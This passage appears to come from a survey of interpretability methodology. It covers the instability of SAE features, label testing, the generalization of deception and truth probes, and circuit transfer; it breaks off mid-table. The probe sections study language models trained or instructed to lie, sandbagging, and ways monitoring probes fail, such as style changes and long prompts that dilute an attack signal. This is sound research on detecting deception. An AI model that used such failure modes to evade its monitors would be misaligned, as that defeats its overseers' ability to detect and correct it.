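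SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which reads it from the activation, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs twice, once to make the encoder directions as similar as possible and once to do the same for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular).

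Two training runs of an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. For a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M the figure was 42%, and even across nine runs about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. A feature's label doesn't indicate whether the feature appears in other runs. One feature's label, about abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, scored 0.87 out of 1, but the most similar feature in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10 and a different meaning.

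In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger replication and got a more hopeful result. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The researchers also found both kinds in Gemma 2 and Pythia. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

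As a group, though, the unstable features occupy much the same subspace in every run, so they aren't pure noise. Different SAEs seem to divide the same region along different axes. The researchers reproduced this in a synthetic model with 20 true features represented in two dimensions. The SAEs recovered the plane, but the individual features within it differed from one SAE to another. In such a case, a claim about the subspace may be safer than a claim about one direction in it.

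Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The choice of SAE matters more. The main experiment used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Older ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately than the TopK SAEs at a similar sparsity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proposes another training method whose features recur more often than TopK's across three seeds.

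All 96 of these SAEs saw the same text in the same order, so a stable feature is stable with respect to the seed and may still depend on the corpus. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, varied the training data. For Pythia 2.8B, two seeds shared 29% of their features when the SAEs trained on text that the model itself had generated, about 22% on two collections of instructions, and 13% on a third. The authors suggest that the instruction data was too unlike the text Pythia had learned from. But the model's own text was no better than ordinary web text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 9% for the model's own text and 9% to 11% for two web datasets. (These percentages aren't comparable with the 30% above, because the share depends on the size of the SAE, where in the model it sits and how long it trained.)

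The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one common type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that the features would stay the same with more data. The match rates may also be too high, because in two of the paper's three example pairs the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights.

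Ghosh and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on random samples of activations with SAEs trained on samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied samples gave higher label scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. A high average label score can therefore come partly from training on unusual activations, and doesn't show that the SAE represents the model's normal behaviour well.

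### How to test a label

A good check uses several corpora that differ in kind, such as news, novels and forum posts, and withholds at least one from whoever writes the label. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, did a limited version of this when they labelled attention heads. They drew prompts from the Pile, a public collection of many smaller datasets, and confirmed that the top prompts in each case came from at least two of those datasets. They then scored the labels on a separate part of the Pile. For GPT-2 Large the average score was only 0.575, where guessing would score 0.5, so varied prompts don't guarantee a good label.

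A label for a neuron or feature still needs testing on a second corpus, even when it comes with statistical guarantees. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives bounds on how well a label's measured fit generalizes and studies whether the label stays the same across datasets. Such bounds normally cover only new examples from the same population, as a random held-out split does.

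The sample from each corpus should cover the whole activation range and include texts that don't activate the feature. In the earlier three-feature example, the direction d scores highest when f1 and f2 occur together, so its top examples would not show that either one alone also activates it. Wide sampling can be expensive when people rate the examples. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studied neurons in vision models, cut the labelling cost about 30-fold with importance sampling, which shows raters the more informative inputs more often and corrects for this in the final estimate.

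Whoever writes the labels, human or language model, should see random sets of texts mixed in with the real ones, without knowing which are which. The labels for the random sets show how readily the labeller finds patterns where there are none. Random directions should also go through the whole pipeline, and a feature's label must score clearly higher than theirs. Otherwise, the score only shows that nearby points in activation space tend to come from similar texts.

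SAE studies also need an untrained network as a control, because an SAE can find features even in a network that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the automatic labels could still score highly, although few features recurred across seeds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing a similar weakness in causal abstraction, which tries to match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm and can produce explanations even for random networks.

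It is also worth checking whether an SAE feature recurs in an SAE trained with a different seed and, if possible, on different data. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely report this kind of consistency. Published collections of SAEs may not be enough for this check. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Google DeepMind's widely used Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

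Finally, researchers should test the label by writing new texts that fit it and checking whether the feature activates. They should include texts that distinguish the label from rival labels, as Biderman and colleagues also recommend. For example, if a feature labelled "court rulings" might instead respond to legal language, they could write about a ruling in casual language and a company merger in legal language.

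The table below uses invented numbers to show what a failed label looks like. A language model wrote labels for two features using news articles. Each score is the chance that a rater, using only the label, ranks a random active text above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is guessing. For random directions, "active" means the top 1% of texts.

| Corpus (invented data) | Texts that activate "court rulings" | Score of "court rulings" | Score of "dates" | Average score for random directions |
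|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | 1.1% | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Encyclopedia | 0.9% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Forum posts | 1.0% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Novels | 1.2% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

On held-out news, "court rulings" looks like the better label, but on the other corpora its score falls almost to the level of the random directions, while the score for "dates" barely changes. The feature is active about as often in novels as in news, so the low score on novels can't be explained by a lack of activations to test the label on. Since novels contain few court rulings, the feature must be responding to something else that often accompanies court rulings in news articles.

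The researcher can then restrict the claim to news text, or read the passages from the novels that activate the neuron or feature and look for a broader label. The researcher would need to test a new label on a fifth corpus, because they have already seen the results on the first four.

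## Checking a probe on inputs unlike its training data

To build a probe, a researcher starts from a label, such as "the model is lying", and uses training to find a direction that fits it, whereas interpreting a neuron or an SAE feature means starting from a direction and looking for a label.

Most of the probes in this section are logistic regressions. The researcher runs labelled examples through the model and saves the activation vector $x$ from one layer, often averaged over the tokens of the response. The probe then computes

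$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 on the positive examples and close to 0 on the negative ones. The model itself doesn't change. The usual test is the AUROC on a held-out part of the same dataset.

Training uses the 1s and 0s but not the name of the property. Suppose the system prompt told the model to lie in every deceptive example and in no honest one. A researcher who wants a lie detector and one who wants a detector of instructions to lie would then run the same computation and get the same $w$ and $b$. As with the random splits discussed earlier, held-out examples can't be used to tell which name is right.

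### Two labels that always agree

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
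| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on allies could be a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe, because the two columns match. With rivals they are opposites. AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs that the probe ranks correctly, and exchanging the positives and negatives makes every correct pair wrong and every wrong pair correct. So for any probe trained on allies and tested on rivals,

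$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

For example, three rival trials with bit 1 and three with bit 0 make nine pairs. If the probe ranks only one pair correctly, it scores 0.11 as a truth probe and 0.89 as a prescribed-answer probe. The labels alone guarantee that the two scores sum to 1, so checking this on real activations only tests the code. In Jayabahu's data, the scores summed to 1 within rounding error.

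A truth probe can score below chance on a deceptive model even when the truth can still be decoded from the model's activations. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for lying to rivals until it did so on every rival trial tested. A truth probe trained on allies then scored 0.006 on rivals at the final layer, averaged over three training runs of the model. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so the first probe's low score did not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

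The mixed probe can't get this result by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. A linear probe has only one weight for the prescribed answer, and that weight would have to be positive to be right about allies and negative to be right about rivals. To control for the probe reading the symbol the model is about to output, Jayabahu assigned random letters to the two answers in each prompt, so the letter no longer matched the bit.

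The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The probe may also be reading a retained copy of the prompt, which states the bit. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a mixed probe for that version stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying. But even mixed training didn't produce a general truth probe, since probes trained on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when Jayabahu applied them to the inferred bit in the reward-trained model.

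Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will track, either. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 as truth probes on rivals.

The same ambiguity can make one model look different under different prompts. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and trained a new probe on allies for each one. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single fixed probe, trained under a reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 prompts. Under one prompt, both the new probe and the fixed probe were perfect on held-out allies, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. Researchers who compare prompts or training checkpoints should therefore report a fixed probe's scores alongside those of the retrained probes.

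### Aliasing in ordinary datasets

Outside such games, two labels usually agree on most examples but not all. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Correctness usually agrees with the model's own judgement of its answer. Where the two clearly disagreed, probes trained on correctness often gave higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to right answers it rejected.

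Lu also found that the direction associated with self-judgement transferred to other domains above chance in all four models tested, while the direction associated with correctness scored below chance. So a probe can transfer to new domains and still be mislabelled. Transfer shows that the probe detects something the domains have in common, but identifying it requires examples where the candidate properties disagree.

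Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found such examples by accident. Kumar asked Google's Gemma 3 models factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts and labelled each response by its prompt. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. The probes separated these from the honest examples as well as they separated real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both groups in the two models checked. The probes appear to detect the deceptive prompt whether or not the model lies, which may still be useful for monitoring intent.

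### General and specific truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five types of true and false statements (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). They added two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to match what the user believes. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie.

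The probes scored above 0.95 within each domain, and a probe trained on any of the five statement types worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five statement types.

A score below 0.5 makes sense here, because the "honest" examples in the expectation-inverted data are the false statements. A probe that learned literal truth from those labels would rank ordinary statements backwards. But if the probes had learned only literal truth, both transfers would score close to 0, so the probes have probably learned a mixture of features.

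One probe trained on all the domains scored high on each of them, so a single direction can work across these domains even though transfer between some pairs fails. Whether the probe would work on a new domain is still untested, because every domain in the test was also in the training data.

Ying and colleagues also isolated both general and domain-specific truth directions. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this to find several general directions. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 to 1.00, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions, they found others that worked well in one domain and near chance in the rest. A probe trained on one domain can mix general and specific directions, because both help on that domain's test set. So a model can have a general truth direction even if a particular truth probe doesn't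 generalize.

The angle between two probes' directions predicts transfer between their domains, but how well it does so depends on the similarity measure. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variance in transfer scores, while a version that gives more weight to the dimensions along which the test activations vary most explained 98%. Computing it requires a probe trained on the target domain, so it helps explain a failure after the fact but doesn't replace testing the original probe on that domain.

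Further training the model can also change the result. Probes trained on four of the statement types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the version trained for chat.

### Finding the part that transfers

If a general direction exists, data from only one domain might be enough to find it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them, and kept the first 100.

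| Test set | Ordinary probe | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The scores in the last column are close to those of probes trained directly on the test domains (0.936 and 0.869), even though the probe used only 13 or 14 components and its weights still came from role-playing data. So the role-playing data contained enough information, but ordinary training gave more weight to other components. Choosing the components the original probe relied on most didn't help.

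For the middle column, a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component and judged whether the contrast between them would generalize. This needed no data from the test domain and closed 78% of the gap on one insider-trading set and 25% on sandbagging. On the other insider-trading set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, leaving little room for improvement. The method is promising, but it was tested with only one model and one training dataset, and it can't replace a test on the new domain.

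In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) doubt that one deception probe can serve every purpose. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using fixed factual statements, each under an honest and a deceptive system prompt, and tested them on ten datasets of the model's own responses. Probes trained with the standard prompts averaged 0.689 across the datasets and scored 0.374 on the worst. Probes trained on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so here too the information was available.

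Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the training prompts mattered more than anything else they varied. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, averaged 0.721. Matching the prompts to each type of deception raised the average to 0.797, although they picked the best probe after seeing the test scores. They conclude that organizations should choose probes for specific threats. This is consistent with the result from Ying's group, because that group trained its broad probe on examples from every domain, while Natarajan and colleagues trained theirs on simple facts and varied only the prompt.

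### Changes of style and length

Inputs can also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the property being probed. Published deception probes often score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks, and Kumar's probes scored at least 0.998 on every Gemma 3 model tested, from 1B to 27B parameters. Kumar then had the models respond in eight styles, such as pirate, childlike and sarcastic. The average score fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and to 0.485, about chance, for the 27B model.

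Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four to 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Kumar concludes that the original failure came from narrow training data. But in this second experiment, probes trained without the extra styles already scored 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four styles. Kumar attributes the 27B probe's improvement over the first experiment to a change of layer. At 27B, the new layer therefore raised the score on those styles by about 0.44, and the varied training data added only 0.06. The varied data may have helped to choose the layer, since Kumar reselected it in the second experiment. A layer that looks best on clean data may be a poor choice for other inputs.

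For length, the best evidence comes from Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set each probe's threshold on short prompts and then measured its errors on other kinds of input:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
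|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, using the highest window | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the first row. Suppose each of an attack's 1,000 tokens scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1. The attack averages 5 on its own, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it averages −0.993, almost the same as a harmless prompt. The probe may therefore miss the attack even if it responds correctly to every attack token.

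Training on long prompts fixed this but was 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe did nearly as well after training only on shorter inputs, so changing the probe can be cheaper than adding more varied data. More varied data also isn't always enough, since every probe in the table missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks even though the training data included such attacks.

These results use fixed thresholds, while AUROC is computed across all thresholds. If every score drops by the same amount in a new domain, the AUROC stays the same, but the probe may miss every positive example. Anyone who plans to use a probe with a threshold should set it on the training domains and report false positive and false negative rates on other domains. A probe can do well on one and badly on the other, as when one of the Gemini probes caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless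 long prompts.

### Building the matrix

The basic test is a table with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal cells should use held-out examples. Kumar's matrix for the 27B model shows why the other cells matter:

| Trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | Statements that contradict the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
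| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Statements that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 means that in 85% of pairs the probe ranks the honest example as more deceptive than the deceptive one. Reversing the probe would give 0.85 in that domain, but knowing to reverse it requires labels from the domain, and the reversed probe would fail on factual questions. When a score is below 0.5, the first thing to check is whether both datasets code their labels the same way. The next is whether some property's link with the label is reversed between the two domains.

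It could also be chance. For a probe that only guesses, the standard error of the AUROC with $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

With 200 of each, roughly the size of Kumar's test sets, this is 0.029, so guessing would usually score between 0.44 and 0.56. The 0.46 and 0.50 in the table are consistent with guessing, but the 0.15 and 0.22 aren't. Averaging across domains can hide scores this far below chance, because a probe that scores 0.9 in one domain and 0.1 in another averages 0.5.

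The matrix should include both directions of each pair of training and test distributions, because a probe can transfer better in one direction than the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. Probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones, but probes trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones, even with the best combination of token positions. The second direction is the one that matters in practice, since instructed lies are easier to collect. When probes trained on instructed lies also had to tell fabrications from omissions, they correctly classified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications.

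The researcher should choose the layer without looking at the test domains and state how they scaled the probe's inputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* deals with scaling by reporting two scores.

This 2026 paper scores the probe twice, first standardizing the inputs with statistics from the training data, which are all a deployed auditor has, and then with statistics from the test set. If only the second score is good, the problem is probably a change in the scale of the activations. Kumar also checked whether a poor choice of layer explained the low transfer scores and concluded that it didn't. But that check is hard to rely on, because it starts from an average transfer score of 0.60 at 27B, while the average of the cells above is 0.42.

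### Conflict cases and left-out domains

The test set also needs conflict cases for each rival property, like the casual honest statements and formal lies described earlier. For a lie detector, these include true answers given under an instruction to lie and lies told without one. Sometimes a dataset can instead hold the rival property constant. In one test from the auditing paper, both the honest and the lying responses deny knowing something, so the probe can't succeed just by recognizing denials.

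Conflict cases should be scored separately, because a probe can fail on them and still score well overall. Suppose the rival property agrees with the label on 95% of the positives and 95% of the negatives, and the probe follows that property perfectly. Its overall AUROC is 0.95, but its AUROC on the conflict cases is 0.

The remaining test is to train on all the domains except one, test on that one, and repeat for each domain. This is what the all-domain result from Ying's group lacks. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, ran it on Gemma 3 27B for three properties, with several kinds of conversation for each. The table shows how much of the improvement from training remained when the training data left out the kind being tested:

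| Property | Generated training data | Real training data |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 95% | 95% |
| The reply could harm someone | 90% | 76% |
| The reply follows the user's instruction | About 67% | 51% |

Varied training data therefore helps a probe in a new domain only as far as the existing domains cover it. Training on one kind of conversation was nearly enough for detecting high-stakes situations in the other kinds. Failures to follow instructions ranged from unjustified refusals to contradicting a supplied document, and training a probe on one kind of failure helped much less with detecting another.

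When a probe scores badly on a left-out domain, a few labelled examples from that domain may improve it more than many from elsewhere. In Checkervarty's experiments, 7 to 11 generated examples from a typical kind of conversation were enough to reach half of the possible improvement on that kind, for all three properties. For instruction-following, reaching the same point with examples from a mixture of kinds took about five times as many.

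## Checking a circuit or simplified model on new inputs

A circuit depends on the dataset used to find it, just as a probe does. The researcher picks a set of prompts, removes the connections the model doesn't need for those prompts, and presents what is left as the mechanism. The removed connections may matter on other inputs. A second extraction can produce a different circuit, and it is unclear whether the model has a second mechanism or the difference comes from the extraction method.

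### How researchers extract and score a circuit

Automated methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge from one node to a later one means that the later node reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. A common graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, and Pythia 1.4B has about 81,000.

Each prompt needs a corrupted counterpart, as in activation patching. The ACDC method goes through the edges one at a time, replacing the value sent along each with its value on the corrupted prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. A faster method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate every edge's effect on each prompt, averages the estimates over the dataset and keeps the top few percent of edges.

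The researcher then corrupts everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common score for faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything corrupted. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully corrupted model. The score can go above 1 or below 0.

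Faithfulness can go above 1, so prompts where the circuit scores too high can cancel out prompts where it scores too low. Suppose the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names is 4 on each of 100 IOI prompts, and the empty circuit's is 0. The circuit's is 5 on 80 of the prompts and −1 on the other 20. Its average is 3.8, for a faithfulness of 0.95, yet it gives the wrong name a higher logit on a fifth of the prompts and doesn't match the full model on any of them. Another common measure is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. It is never negative, so errors can't cancel, but the average can still be low when the circuit does very badly on a few prompts.

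*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers that had reported this problem by 2024. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that aggregate faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs, and that the score depends on how one ablates the rest of the model. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs not designed to break it.

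### Simplified models that match only in distribution

A circuit or simplified model that agrees almost perfectly with the full model on every prompt in a test set may not do so on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) by simplifying what an attention head works with, rather than removing components.

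One experiment trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The first layer of the trained models seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seemed to use the depth to attend to that opening bracket.

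An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one. The group simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

- They projected the queries and keys onto the few directions that accounted for most of their variation in 1,000 training sequences.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.
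- They made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position.

The group then compared each simplified model with the original. Four dimensions were enough for the first method's model to match the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on new sentences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On sentences with unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model diverged from it considerably. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have concluded that the original generalizes worse than it does.

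The third simplification erred the other way, doing slightly better than the original model on sentences nested more deeply than any in training. The original was right about 75% of the time on those sentences, and the two matched on everything else. This simplification doesn't use any data, so fitting to the training inputs can't fully explain the mismatch. The original model's attention spreads over several positions, which seems to cause errors at new depths that the simplified version can't make.

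Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predicted the next character of Java code, when they tested the models on code with deeper nesting and on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, and smaller where many local clues help. This is a problem for circuit research, which tends to study tasks of the first kind.

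### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractor words and then the first five words again, and the model should repeat the target. The rule is the same in all five conditions, but the words differ in how often they occur in Pythia's training data. Four conditions each use one frequency band, and the fifth mixes the bands. The group used ACDC to extract three circuits per model and condition, each from fresh prompts, for a total of 75.

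In the 1.4B model, circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits extracted twice from the same band. Edge overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) averaged 0.37 between bands and 0.39 between repeated extractions. This difference was statistically reliable in every model, but it was never more than 0.032. The low overlap between bands and the larger circuits for rarer words made the circuits look specialized. Without the repeated extractions, the group could easily have mistaken the method's instability for specialization.

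When the group tested the circuits on other bands, they did nearly as well as on their own:

| Model | Average accuracy on own condition | Average accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia 160M | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia 410M | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia 1B | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 88% | 86% |

The edges found in all five conditions weren't enough by themselves, and in the 1.4B model they kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But in every model above 70M, adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit. So the conditions share a working circuit, and ACDC finds a slightly different version of it each time. One likely reason is that the model has redundant routes, so ACDC can delete either of two as long as it keeps the other.

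The paper also reports that "band-specific" edges helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. This is probably weaker evidence than it sounds. In all five models, the accuracy these edges added equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added every edge outside the strict core, including many that several bands share. If so, it mostly repeats the comparison in the table.

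A test that didn't use the circuits gave a similar result. The group patched in final-position activations from a prompt in another band, and in models with at least 160M parameters the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Success rates for patching between bands and within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. However, these results come from each model's best layer, which was usually close to the last. The model may have already found the answer by then, so the test is better evidence of how the model stores the answer than of how it computes it.

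The group built a positive control, because finding no difference means little if the method can't detect one. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt, and under the other it recalls a memorized pairing. Six models learned both rules and passed a separate check. Ablating the attention heads in the layers after the first damaged copying but not recall, while ablating the MLPs in those layers damaged recall but not copying.

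The usual procedure detected the difference in all six. When the test was a choice between the two rules' answers, circuits scored 99.9% on their own rule and 57.7% on the other. This control is reassuring, but the difference was very large. It doesn't show that the procedure would separate two mechanisms that share most of their components, as mechanisms in a pretrained model might.

A small difference between the bands may also be real. Circuits kept a statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band in every model. The group attributes this advantage to the choice of ablation, because it vanished with zero ablation. But zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near-zero accuracy, which left almost no room for an advantage to appear.

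### Edge-level and source-level scores

A circuit's score also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. In edge-level scoring, only the selected edges carry clean activations. In source-level scoring, if a component has at least one selected edge, all its outgoing edges carry clean activations. If an early head has 1,000 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three of them, source-level scoring also restores the other 997.

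For the edges found in all five conditions, source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 points in the 1.4B model, from about 12% to about 97%. A researcher who saw only the 97% figure would think that this small set of edges was nearly the whole mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies score whole components in this way.

Source-level scoring is acceptable if the claim is only that certain heads are sufficient, but it doesn't support a claim about how those heads are connected. It can also make different circuits look equally good, because it adds back the edges on which they differ. The group recommends reporting edge-level scores as the main result and source-level scores as an upper bound.

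Even edge-level scoring can miss differences. ACDC usually keeps or removes each edge at every position in the prompt at once. If two conditions use the same edges at different positions, their circuits will look the same and transfer perfectly.

### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and wrote 32 variants that change the wording, difficulty or subject matter but not the task. For IOI, one variant has three people, and another uses "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. In the entity-binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one box. Some of the variants differ in which box the question is about, from the first to the eighth.

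The group extracted a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested each circuit on the other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the tested variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
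| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred both ways, so it is risky to speak of "the IOI circuit" even in the model where researchers have studied it most. But only 7 of the 136 pairs failed both ways, and failing both ways is the group's strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

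The group also showed that a circuit can have high faithfulness without being a single mechanism. In Llama, a circuit extracted from arithmetic prompts scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit extracted from entity-binding prompts scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit of the same size, extracted from an equal mix of both kinds of prompts, scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. Only 28% of its edges appeared in both single-task circuits, while 70% appeared in just one. The mixed circuit was mostly two circuits joined together, which couldn't be seen from its scores.

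As a remedy, the researchers suggest sorting the prompts by which edges matter for each one and extracting a circuit from each group. This worked best for the seven pairs that failed both ways, which were the clearest cases. The sorting mostly separated their two variants, and in four of these pairs the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right.

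### How both results can be true

The first study replaced common words with rare ones, which doesn't change what the model has to do in the copying task. The second study added a third person to IOI sentences, which does change what the model has to do, and asked about the eighth box instead of the first, which may change it too. The second study's most similar task to copying is sequence completion, where the model also continues a repeated sequence. All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways, so the studies agree where they overlap.

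They also read their transfer results differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the copying task with and without its distractor words in Pythia 160M:

| Circuit extracted from | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
|---|---|---|
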